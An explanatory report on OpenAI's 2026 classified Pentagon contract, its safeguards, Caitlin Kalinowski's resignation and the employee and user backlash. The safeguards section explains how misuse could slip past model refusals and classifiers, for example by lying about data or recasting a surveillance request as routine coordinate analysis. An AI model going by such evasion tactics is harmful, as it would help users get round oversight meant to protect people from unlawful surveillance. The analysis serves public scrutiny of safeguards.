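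The most natural reading of the contract permits the target list. An officer approves each target, so the model does not "independently direct" anything, and that approval also satisfies the part of the clause about high-stakes decisions. OpenAI could add that its red line on autonomous weapons has not been crossed, since no weapon here selects its own target. The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, not the software.

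Critics would say the officer's approval is a formality. In a few seconds, the officer can notice an obvious mistake, such as a target in the wrong country, but can't check why the model chose a building. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that the usual phrase, "meaningful human control", is too vague, and that "deliberate, conscious judgment" is what matters. By that standard, the officer may be authorizing the strikes without judging them. If so, the case also comes close to crossing OpenAI's third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions.

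A quick approval may be the last step in a longer process. Analysts might have spent days on the same buildings, and lawyers might already have cleared them. If the model only sorted their work, a few seconds could be enough. But if it found the targets itself, the officer is relying on evidence that no person has examined.

Even a careful officer can be misled by bad data. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. NOTUS does not report that an AI model chose the school. But if an officer and a model rely on the same outdated label, the officer has little chance of catching the error, however long the review takes.

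Kalinowski's phrase does not clearly cover this case, because a human authorized every strike. A rule that addressed the problem would have to set a standard for how approval is given, such as requiring the officer to examine the evidence for each target and record a reason. The published weapons clause sets no such standard.

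## How OpenAI says the limits are enforced

In its statement of 28 February, OpenAI described four safeguards in addition to the contract's wording: models that keep their safety training, classifiers that the company runs and updates itself, staff with security clearances, and the right to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes the models and classifiers.

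Suppose an officer uploads phone-location records that the Pentagon bought from a data broker and asks for the home address of everyone who attended a protest in Denver. The model might refuse. If it didn't, a classifier might recognize the request and block the answer. If the classifier missed it, an OpenAI researcher with a security clearance might find the exchange later, and OpenAI could complain or terminate the agreement.

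### What the model and the classifiers can detect

OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. But the classified models could still refuse much less often than the public ones, and a military customer would need them to. Biddle found, for example, that the public ChatGPT won't help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

The Pentagon's disputed request for "minimal refusal rates" appeared in a definition of "OpenAI Mission Models", versions designed for national security work. A contract document dated 27 February also has a heading about testing and refining these models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, so outsiders can't tell what the classified models still refuse.

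A classifier typically scores each request or answer by how closely it resembles the forbidden uses in the classifier's training examples. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or alerts someone. This would work well if an officer typed "find out where these protesters live", but less well if the officer uploaded a table of coordinates and asked where each phone was overnight. The coordinates would show that the phones were in Denver, but not whether their owners were U.S. persons, whether the Pentagon had bought the data or whether a judge had approved the search.

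Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. A model lacks information about whether a human will review its output or whether its data comes from Americans, he wrote, and users can often get around its refusals by lying about the data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The percentages are a competitor's guess, but the argument is sound and also applies to Claude.

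The limit on weapons is even harder to enforce with a classifier. If an officer asks for a ranked list of buildings to bomb, the classifier can recognize the subject, but it can't determine how carefully the officer will check the list, because the officer decides that after the model has produced it.

More context would make the limits easier to enforce. OpenAI could require users to state the legal authority for a search, or look for patterns across many requests from one account. It could also refuse accounts to particular offices. This is probably the best way to keep out the intelligence agencies, because the software would only have to check who was asking. OpenAI has not said whether it does any of this.

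Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and a classifier that catches 95 per cent of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the system blocked every flagged request, it would stop thousands of legitimate ones, possibly during combat. If it only raised an alert, someone with a security clearance would have to read about 10,000 exchanges to find 95 violations.

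### What OpenAI's cleared staff do

OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop". In discussions of weapons, that phrase usually means that a person approves each action. OpenAI explains that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like periodic review.

Under the contract document of 27 February, which Biddle obtained, OpenAI engineers are to work inside the military and help personnel use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run US military operations. Their job under the clause is to make the system useful to the commands, though they might also notice misuse.

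The same document has a section called "System Oversight", which may set out what OpenAI can monitor, but the government redacted the whole section. The records Biddle received on Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms, because he was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified work.

OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. To do that, its staff would need to see every use, or at least a sample that the Pentagon did not choose. A security clearance does not guarantee that access, since people with clearances may see only what their work requires. OpenAI has not said whether its researchers can read the records of every operation, whom they would tell about a violation, or whether the company could inform Congress or the public.

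Some of this was unsettled when Kalinowski resigned. Three days earlier, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had given themselves three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. They have not published the results.

### If OpenAI blocks a lawful request

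The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI controls software that could block some of them. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) asks whether the contract or the software would prevail if they conflicted. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks Hegseth's January memorandum suggests how the Pentagon would answer. The memorandum tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could cover a model's refusals as well as a supplier's written rules.

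Sam Altman had told staff that the government would not force a model to do a task it had refused. But at a staff meeting in the week after the deal, he was less confident, saying he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI may therefore have a commercial reason to loosen its filter, even if it has the right to keep it strict.

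Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud deployment and safety software might restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the bans Anthropic wanted.

The public does not know who would settle a dispute over what is "lawful". Biddle's records suggest that the classified agreement is an amendment to OpenAI's $200 million prototype contract of 2025. If so, the two deals are more closely connected than OpenAI implied by announcing them separately, and press reports that linked Kalinowski's resignation to the $200 million contract were more accurate than they seemed.

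It would also mean the agreement is an "other transaction agreement", like the 2025 contract. In an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. That law does not cover other transaction agreements, so OpenAI would have only the procedures and remedies it negotiated. Poulson, who reports on military technology contracts, says these agreements are also exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database.

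In the meantime, the Pentagon would act on its own lawyers' view of the law, and OpenAI might not know what that view was. Laperruque cites secret memos from 2001 in which the Justice Department claimed that dragnet surveillance of Americans was legal. Officials treated the memos as law until the government withdrew them as unsound.

Termination is a blunt remedy because it takes the model away from every user, including those who have done nothing wrong. It may also be unavailable in wartime. The Washington Post, which Tillipman cites, reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. OpenAI could expect similar treatment once commanders depended on its models.

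The only joint forum OpenAI has announced is a working group. On 2 March it said the Pentagon planned to bring together leaders of the main AI laboratories, cloud providers, and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI described the group as a forum for "ongoing dialogue" and did not mention any power to investigate violations or settle disputes. There appears to be no public report that the group had met by early December 2026.

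### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI claims that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force in February 2026. During a question session on X, a user asked which clause does this. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, quoted the published weapons clause. When the user pressed her, she said OpenAI had "intended" the words "applicable law" to mean the law when the contract was signed, according to *Two quotes from the OpenAI DoW AMA*.

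The published clauses do not say that. They give a date for the weapons directive, but not for Executive Order 12333 or the Pentagon's other directives. The year in "Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978" is part of the law's name and can hardly refer to the 1978 text, since Congress added Section 702 thirty years later.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that a court would apply the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model. Companies that want a contract governed by the law as it stood at signing add a "freezing clause", mostly in international investment agreements. They would not need one if the phrase "applicable law" already had that effect.

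Howard and Versweyveld's closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, but Congress abolished those rules in 1989. The banks' contracts required them to follow all applicable laws, and Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as holding that these included laws passed later.

They also doubt that an explicit freezing clause would bind the government. That is less convincing for this agreement, because most of their cases concern people who wanted a contract to protect them from a new restriction. OpenAI's supposed clause would instead have the Pentagon promise not to do certain things even if Congress later allowed them. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) says that suppliers can restrict how the government uses their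 products, depending on the type of contract and what they negotiate. In *Winstar*, Congress could change the rules, but the government was still liable to the banks for breach of contract.

OpenAI could therefore probably have asked for an enforceable promise tied to the rules of February 2026. The other lawyers who commented doubted that the published text contained one:

- Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the only real restriction beyond obeying the law was that the Pentagon must follow its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants.
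- Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent such changes.
- Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, agreed with an OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, who had called everything after "all lawful use" essentially "window dressing".

Tillipman was more cautious, because the unpublished part of the agreement might explain how the freeze works. Howard and Versweyveld accept that this part could contain a freezing clause, but they would expect OpenAI to have published the language that best supported its case. Whether the agreement has such a clause has mattered more since June, when President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the weapons directive.

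### What the Pentagon has confirmed

Almost everything known about the safeguards comes from OpenAI. Hegseth reposted Altman's announcement on 27 February but added no statement, and his department did not respond to NTD. Emil Michael, who had negotiated the deal, called OpenAI a "reliable and steady partner", according to News Central TV's *OpenAI Signs New Pentagon AI Deal*, but that remark does not explain what the contract requires.

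Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote on X that the contract started from "all lawful use", cited existing legal authorities and included "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". He also wrote that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. The blogger thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, took this as confirmation that OpenAI had accepted language Anthropic considered meaningless. Lewin's account supports OpenAI's claim that safety mechanisms exist, but he did not speak for the Pentagon.

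Before the amendment, Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said both sides agreed that the contract ruled out analysing bulk purchased data on Americans. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that interpretation. After the amendment, an unnamed Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". This confirms that the Pentagon accepted the new language, but not that it interprets it as OpenAI does.

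The contract document of 27 February is better evidence, since it came from the government. It confirms the provision for OpenAI engineers and includes an oversight section. But the government has been confused about its own records. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document with the "minimal refusal rates" clause was the signed contract, withdrew the statement within hours, and later said the document was not the final version. In September a Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, publicly supported OpenAI on this point, saying the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

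OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept the same month that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, including a ban on using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published ban is narrower, so either an unpublished clause is stricter or Evans overstated the ban.

### "More guardrails" than Anthropic

OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The claim is plausible for monitoring, because Anthropic told a court that it could not see how the military used Claude on a partner's classified platform, while OpenAI says it runs its own filters and has staff with security clearances.

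Anthropic's terms were probably stricter than OpenAI's about what the customer may do. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, says Anthropic believed its existing contract preserved both its red lines. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted those lines to hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI may therefore have more ways to detect violations but prohibit fewer uses.

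A fair comparison would need both companies' full contracts, including the redacted oversight section and any right the Pentagon has to override a refusal. It would also need test results. Independent testers with clearances could give both companies' classified models the same forbidden requests, some worded openly and some disguised as routine analysis, and count how many each system stopped. They would also have to include legitimate requests, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The comparison would also need records of how many real violations each company had found and what happened next. None of this is public, and OpenAI qualified its own comparison with the words "based on what we know".

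## Kalinowski's stated reasons, March to May 2026

Kalinowski explained her resignation in a few short posts in March 2026 and in about two and a half minutes of a podcast released in May. She worded her reasons carefully, but some press coverage attributed to her a stronger accusation against OpenAI than she had made.

### The first post

Goldman reproduced Kalinowski's seven-sentence post of 7 March in full. Kalinowski began by saying that she had resigned, that she cared deeply about the robotics team and that the decision "wasn't an easy call". She didn't say when she had decided to leave or whether she had first objected inside the company.

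Her next sentence was "AI has an important role in national security." So the resignation was not a protest against military work in general. This fits her record, since she joined OpenAI ten months after it dropped its ban on military uses and stayed through the partnership with Anduril and the $200 million prototype contract.

Kalinowski objected that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She was not objecting to surveillance that a court has approved, or to a drone strike that a person has authorized.

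The word "lines" is ambiguous. Kalinowski may have meant that OpenAI crossed two limits with too little thought, or that it decided too quickly where the limits should be. The word "deliberation" favours the second, milder meaning, because someone who thinks her employer has agreed to something plainly wrong would normally want it to stop rather than discuss it more. Amodei, for comparison, had refused the Pentagon's demand as a matter of conscience. Kalinowski's sentence leaves open whether OpenAI could have been right to accept the same terms after more thought. She may also have been understating her view, as people often do when they leave a job on good terms.

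"This was about principle, not people," she went on, adding that she had "deep respect for Sam and the team" and was proud of what they had built. She didn't say which principle she meant. Altman negotiated the agreement himself, over the phone, so it is a little hard to separate the decision from the people involved. Her distinction makes most sense if she blamed the way OpenAI makes such decisions and thought better rules would have slowed down any chief executive, including one she admired.

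She did not leave the field. According to Michigan Public, she planned a short break but was still "very focused" on physical AI.

### The follow-up

The post had 1.3 million views within six hours, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Head of Robotics Resigns*. Kalinowski soon clarified her objection, writing that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined". She called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and added, "These are too important for deals or announcements to be rushed."

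Governance here means how a company makes decisions, such as who has to approve a contract, whom the leaders must consult and what has to be ready before they sign. Kalinowski did not name the step she thought OpenAI had skipped. When someone asked how many employees had left since the deal, she said she couldn't "share any internal details". The same discretion may explain why she did not say more about the skipped step.

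She also moved between "the announcement" and "deals" when describing what was rushed. If OpenAI rushed only the announcement, the terms might have been fine but badly explained. If it rushed the deal, it agreed to terms before it had worked them out. The words "without the guardrails defined" suggest that she meant the deal as well, because undefined guardrails are a problem with the terms themselves.

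### Process and substance

Critics of the agreement made two complaints that are easily confused. The complaint about process is that OpenAI decided too quickly or without consulting people it should have asked. The complaint about substance is that the terms permit uses that are wrong.

Either complaint could be right without the other. If OpenAI had spent three months consulting its safety teams, its board and outside lawyers before signing the same February text, nobody could have called the decision rushed, but the Pentagon could still have argued that the contract let it search the purchased phone records of protesters. An airtight ban that Altman and Emil Michael agreed on in a single phone call would have protected the protesters, but the process would still have been poor.

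Kalinowski complained about how OpenAI reached its decision, using the words "deliberation", "rushed" and "governance". She never wrote that the agreement permits either of the uses she named, that OpenAI had broken a promise, or that it should cancel the deal.

Some signs suggest that the terms worried her too. Of the many possible military uses of a language model, she singled out the same two that Anthropic had refused. The words "first and foremost" imply that governance was not her only concern. Her phrase about guardrails applies to both the terms and the process, since a contract with undefined limits is a bad contract as well as a hasty one. She probably had doubts about what the agreement allowed the Pentagon to do, but she did not make them her public reason for leaving.

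### What the press made of it

Several outlets reported the complaint much as she made it. The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, which drew on Reuters and CNBC, led with her view that OpenAI had not taken enough time. The Next Web quoted her follow-up post and noted that it was more precise than the first. Michigan Public reported that she thought the company had not defined its guardrails well enough before announcing the agreement.

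Goldman's headline attributed Kalinowski's resignation to "concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons". This fairly describes the subjects of her first post but leaves out what she said about them. A reader who saw only the headline would assume she thought the agreement allowed both.

eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* went further. Kalinowski did write "lines", but the word "crossed" was eWeek's own. The same article goes on to quote her follow-up and explains that she left over how the company is run, which is hard to square with the headline.

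Outlook Business also reported that she said the deal had crossed ethical lines and that she had criticized it as "opportunistic". That word does not appear in the posts other outlets quoted. It came from a memo Altman had written to his staff.

Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* also read too much into Kalinowski's remark about lethal autonomy. It argued that because she led robotics, the remark came with "some knowledge of what kinds of AI-powered robots OpenAI has in mind". She may well have known about unannounced robots, but the agreement covers models in data centres, the laboratory's known work was on household chores, and nothing she has published hints at a plan to arm a robot. Her job is a reason to take her seriously on how machines behave in the physical world, but it isn't evidence of a secret weapons project.

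### Whether OpenAI rushed

Before Kalinowski resigned, Altman had conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that he said this in a question session on X on the night of Saturday 28 February. Briefly's *5 big takeaways from Sam Altman's Saturday night AMA* reported that he expected people to keep describing OpenAI as "rushed and uncareful" if the deal failed to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry.

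Altman went a little further in an internal memo about the amendment, which Nolan (2026) quoted at length in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. He wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out on Friday, because the issues were "super complex, and demand clear communication". He said the company had been trying to "avoid a much worse outcome", but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

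The Next Web called Kalinowski's statement "more candid than anything OpenAI itself has said about the deal". That is hard to accept, since OpenAI's own word for the deal, "sloppy", is harsher than any she used.

Still, Altman admitted to less than she alleged. He acknowledged that the company had "definitely rushed", and he discussed the "optics", how the deal "looked" and the need for clearer communication. But he did not say in these remarks that OpenAI had agreed to terms before working out the limits, so they do not confirm that the guardrails were undefined.

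The amendment is better evidence for that. OpenAI went back to the Pentagon and obtained a clause on purchased data, which the published February text did not mention. If the only problem had been poor communication, it could have published a clearer explanation and left the contract alone. OpenAI said the change was meant to make its principles "as clear as possible", which understates the change. The two sides were also still negotiating the technical safeguards in the week she resigned.

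Her phrase would be too strong if she meant there were no guardrails at all, because OpenAI had chosen its red lines and considered some technical controls before the deal. It is accurate if she meant that OpenAI announced the agreement before the two sides had settled what those limits would be in practice.

Axios reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to adjust the contract after a widespread backlash, and that the deal had seemed to be "on thin ice" unless they dealt with the worry about surveillance. A defender of OpenAI could point out that it fixed the contract within three days, which many companies would not have done, but a review before signing is supposed to find the kind of gap that readers of the published extracts found after the announcement. This gap was not obscure, since Amodei had published a warning about purchased data the day before OpenAI made its deal.

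### Five days after the amendment

OpenAI announced the amendment on 2 March, and Kalinowski resigned on 7 March. The posts that news outlets quoted do not mention the amendment, so any explanation of the timing is partly guesswork.

She may have thought that the amendment did not go far enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "a significant improvement" on surveillance, according to Nolan, but said it "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to". The amendment therefore left the February terms on autonomous weapons, one of the two concerns Kalinowski had named, unchanged.

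Or she may have thought no amendment could help. If she objected to OpenAI settling such large questions in a few days, new wording could not fix that. OpenAI also wrote the amendment in a few days, which may have strengthened her objection.

The five days may also mean very little. She could have decided to leave on the weekend of the announcement and spent the following week telling her team and arranging her departure. No published account gives the date of her decision.

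Kalinowski's own words best fit the view that the amendment was irrelevant to her objection. She complained that the announcement "was rushed", and later changes to the contract could not alter that. But it would be a mistake to use her resignation as evidence against the amended surveillance clauses, because she has not said publicly that she studied them and found them inadequate.

### OpenAI's reply

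Goldman published OpenAI's two-sentence reply with the news of the resignation. The company said it believed the agreement created "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" while making its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". It recognized that people had "strong views about these issues" and said it would continue to discuss them with "employees, government, civil society and communities around the world".

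OpenAI's response addressed the claim that the agreement permits surveillance and killer robots, but hardly addressed the objection that the company decided too fast. OpenAI did not say how long it had considered the two issues, who had reviewed the terms or what it would do differently next time. It told the public that it opposed the uses Kalinowski had named, though she had not accused it of favouring them.

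Only the promise of discussion concerns process, and it is about the future. "Continue" implies that OpenAI was already having this discussion with its employees. For most of them, the only known chance to ask about the agreement beforehand was a meeting a few hours before Altman announced it.

Goldman's article appeared shortly after noon Eastern time and quotes only the original post, so OpenAI may have written its first reply before Kalinowski clarified that governance was her main concern. That excuse doesn't apply to the statement The Decoder published on 9 March. OpenAI had had two days to read the clarification by then, and it used the statement to dispute her job title.

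OpenAI could have given a better reply by repeating Altman's earlier statement that the company had moved too fast and announcing a remedy. Nolan reported on 3 March that outside analysts and some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. That remedy would have come late, but it would have addressed the complaint Kalinowski made.

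### The podcast interview

On 17 May, Lenny Rachitsky released a 99-minute interview with Kalinowski on *Lenny's Podcast*, his programme about building technology products. They talked mostly about headsets, robots and supply chains. Her account of leaving OpenAI starts at 1:15:38.

She gave the same reasons as in March, according to Recall's *How to ship hardware in the AI era* (2026), a machine-made summary of the episode. She was concerned about the speed and governance of the announcement and the lack of defined guardrails. She still had friends at OpenAI and respected its people, and she would not disclose internal information. She also praised Altman for pushing people to think bigger by asking "Why not more?", which suggests that she meant it when she said her resignation was about "principle, not people".

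Kalinowski's consistency counts in her favour. In the interview, published ten weeks after she resigned, she kept to her complaint about how OpenAI had made the decision. By then, critics had publicly criticised the contract's wording in detail, and she could easily have adopted their arguments.

Recall's machine-made paraphrase adds that Kalinowski said she left partly to put her personal boundaries first, and that she wanted to encourage other people to do the same. Such a boundary concerns what someone is willing to take part in, so the remark is closer to a complaint about substance than anything in her posts, but the paraphrase is weak evidence for so fine a point.

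Earlier in the interview she described one such boundary. According to another machine-made summary, from the website Video Highlight, she chooses not to work for companies that make lethal technology but accepts that building the future takes people with different views. Recall's version puts more emphasis on her belief that some people have to be willing to do that work.

Kalinowski did not object to military work itself. "We need to invest a lot more in drones than in aircraft carriers," she says in a transcript reposted on the website Personal Learnings, where she also predicts that war will probably change more than consumer electronics in the next two years. According to Recall, she argues that stopping a missile costs more than sending one, so a defender who relies on expensive interceptors loses money on every exchange. She adds that China can build drones in very large numbers, while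 the United States has let much of the supply chain for robots and drones move abroad, including the magnets and the actuators, the motors that turn power into movement. The comparison with aircraft carriers came from Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, who went on to build military hardware.

Kalinowski wants her country to have more of a kind of weapon she would not make herself. These views are consistent, because a rule about one's own work need not apply to everybody. Plenty of people want an army but would refuse to join it. Critics might call her position comfortable, particularly for a director of Axon, even though Axon designs its Tasers to incapacitate people, not kill them.

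Her support for drones also makes the question of "human authorization" more pressing, because someone who wants large numbers of drones and a human decision behind each killing has to say what a drone should do when jamming cuts it off from its operator.

### Was haste a good enough reason to resign?

The best argument for Kalinowski is that most employees had to judge the agreement mainly by how the company reached it. They could see neither the full contract nor the classified work, so they could not tell whether the terms were good. But they knew that the company had settled the terms in less than three days and then reopened them over a weekend, and they could infer from this how much care had gone into the parts they couldn't see.

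How OpenAI made decisions also mattered. The company could amend the wording on purchased data, but if it kept deciding such things the same way, it would make the next military agreement just as hastily. That agreement might have involved robots, and Kalinowski was building a robotics programme.

Kalinowski's hardware background may have made her less tolerant of haste than her colleagues in software. On the podcast, according to Recall, she said that a hardware team can revise a product only four or five times before mass production, so it has to set its goals early and stick to them. She described how two groups of engineers working on a Quest headset had understood the same camera specification differently, and her team had to change the design to rescue the product. Recall does not attribute to her a comparison with the Pentagon agreement, but OpenAI and the Pentagon had also agreed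 to wording that they might read differently. A software engineer could reply that a contract can be revised after it is signed, much as an app can be updated, and that OpenAI fixed this one within days. That approach is reasonable at least until the military starts relying on the model.

In comments on the news, Slashdot readers debated the usual objection to resigning, that Kalinowski could have stayed and argued. One thought she had given up her influence for virtue signalling, and another asked, "What if you can't influence the outcome from the inside?" That question was relevant to Kalinowski because she had no known part in the Pentagon talks.

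Other employees spoke up without leaving. Leo Gao made his "window dressing" criticism on X, and Fortune reported it on 2 March, the day OpenAI announced the amendment. His post may have had little to do with the change, but the wider outcry clearly had an effect. Kalinowski resigned after the amendment, so her resignation could not have contributed to it. She may have argued her case internally that week, but she has not said so publicly.

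The published amendment left the weapons clause unchanged and did not address her complaint about how OpenAI makes decisions. The narrower objection that the amended text had already dealt with part of her concern would therefore be strong only if she had complained about surveillance alone.

Altman defended the speed of the agreement as necessary to prevent something worse, and he may have sincerely believed that. But the Friday deadline was Anthropic's, and no published account mentions one for OpenAI. Altman himself said that nobody had threatened the company. If he had waited a week, he would have risked losing the work to xAI or Google. That is a commercial reason to hurry, and a weak reply to someone who thinks the subject was too important to rush.

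The main weakness in Kalinowski's case is that she never said how much deliberation would have been enough. She might have wanted a board vote, approval from the safety teams or just another week. As a result, OpenAI can't show that it has fixed the problem, and colleagues who agree with her don't know what to ask for. Confidentiality may have kept her from describing what went wrong inside the company, but she could still have proposed a rule, such as that OpenAI must not announce a military agreement until its safety staff have read the final text.

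## Protest, lost users and the contest with Anthropic for staff

Most of the OpenAI employees who protested in public kept their jobs, and the largest protest began before OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon. In the last days of February, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse" to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

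The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total above 200. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* then counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and reported that about half the signers had given their names. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*, 96 OpenAI employees had signed before the company announced its agreement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March. The highest published figure, nearly 1,000, comes from TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

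These counts are a poor measure of opposition to OpenAI's agreement. The 96 signed before they could have read any of its terms. Altman said the agreement contained the limits they were asking for, so an employee who believed him could sign the letter and still support the deal. The later totals combine signatures from two companies, and HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* says the letter also circulated among former staff.

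OpenAI vice presidents and department heads signed a second letter, asking the Pentagon to withdraw its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Signing carried little risk for them because Altman had publicly taken the same position. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, filed an amicus brief (a statement to a court from people who are not parties to the case). The group, which included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, argued that punishing Anthropic would damage the whole American AI industry.

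### The argument inside OpenAI

Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X on the morning of 2 March that he personally didn't think "this deal was worth it". Nolan reported that the post drew nearly 500,000 views. Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that McLaughlin later called the internal discussion "overwhelming" but said he was proud to work somewhere people could speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at the company, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the amended wording. She then reposted legal analyses on both sides, including one that called the wording "weasel language".

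An employee who spoke to Gold anonymously said many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon. Many also accepted that OpenAI should support the government while the United States competes with China, but felt the company had rushed such an important contract. Kalinowski made a similar complaint when she resigned a few days later, so her objection was probably common at OpenAI. Other employees were annoyed that outsiders were treating Anthropic as a hero despite its years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir.

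Some OpenAI staff also defended the agreement. The Information reported that Altman, Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak tried to calm their colleagues. Barak, whose work has focused on AI safety, argued that the contract gave more protection against both disputed uses than Anthropic's contract did, according to Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying*. Mulligan wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". She also said that OpenAI had accepted the words "all lawful uses" but had made the Pentagon define the laws that constrained it, Fortune (2026) reported.

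Altman appealed to democracy in his defence, writing on X that people should be "terrified" by the idea of a private company deciding what is ethical on the gravest questions, Gizmodo reported. The argument has considerable merit, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But OpenAI had itself decided what was ethical when it announced three red lines, so Altman's argument can only be about how many such decisions a company should make.

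At an all-staff meeting on Tuesday 3 March, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea (NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*). He gave the example of someone who approved of the strike on Iran and disapproved of the invasion of Venezuela, and said, "You don't get to weigh in on that" (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*).

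This is consistent with having red lines if OpenAI judges only whether a use breaks the contract and leaves the military to judge whether the operation is wise. In practice the two judgments are hard to separate. To find out whether a strike crossed the red line on autonomous weapons, OpenAI would have to ask how the military had carried it out, and the Pentagon had resented that kind of question from Anthropic after the raid in Venezuela.

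### Uninstalls and the App Store

The best-known figure from the public backlash is a 295 per cent rise in people in the United States removing the ChatGPT app from their phones, reported by the market-research firm Sensor Tower. According to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, the figure compares uninstalls on Saturday 28 February, the day after the agreement, with those on the Friday. Uninstalls almost quadrupled, but the figure covers only those two days. The Next Web and others reported it without the comparison, which makes it read very differently.

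Lee sets the 295 per cent against an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous 30 days. That baseline is less useful than it looks. If uninstalls had really grown by 9 per cent every day, they would have multiplied thirteenfold in a month:

1.09³⁰ ≈ 13.3

The 9 per cent must be an average of daily rises and falls in a volatile series. A number that doubles one day and halves the next ends where it began, but its average daily change is plus 25 per cent. The same analysis includes a sounder comparison, in which the daily average from 28 February to 3 March was 200 per cent higher than in the previous 30 days, or about triple. Sensor Tower gave only percentages, so outsiders cannot work out what share of ChatGPT's users left.

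Its other figures suggest that the share was small. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but it was only 2 per cent lower than the week before, so much of the fall was probably the ordinary weekend dip. Downloads rose by 14 per cent on the Friday, then fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, ending about 6 per cent below Thursday's figure. Visits to the website dropped more, by 17 per cent from the previous week. The anger was clearest in the app's reviews, which included more than 5,000 one-star ratings on 2 March alone.

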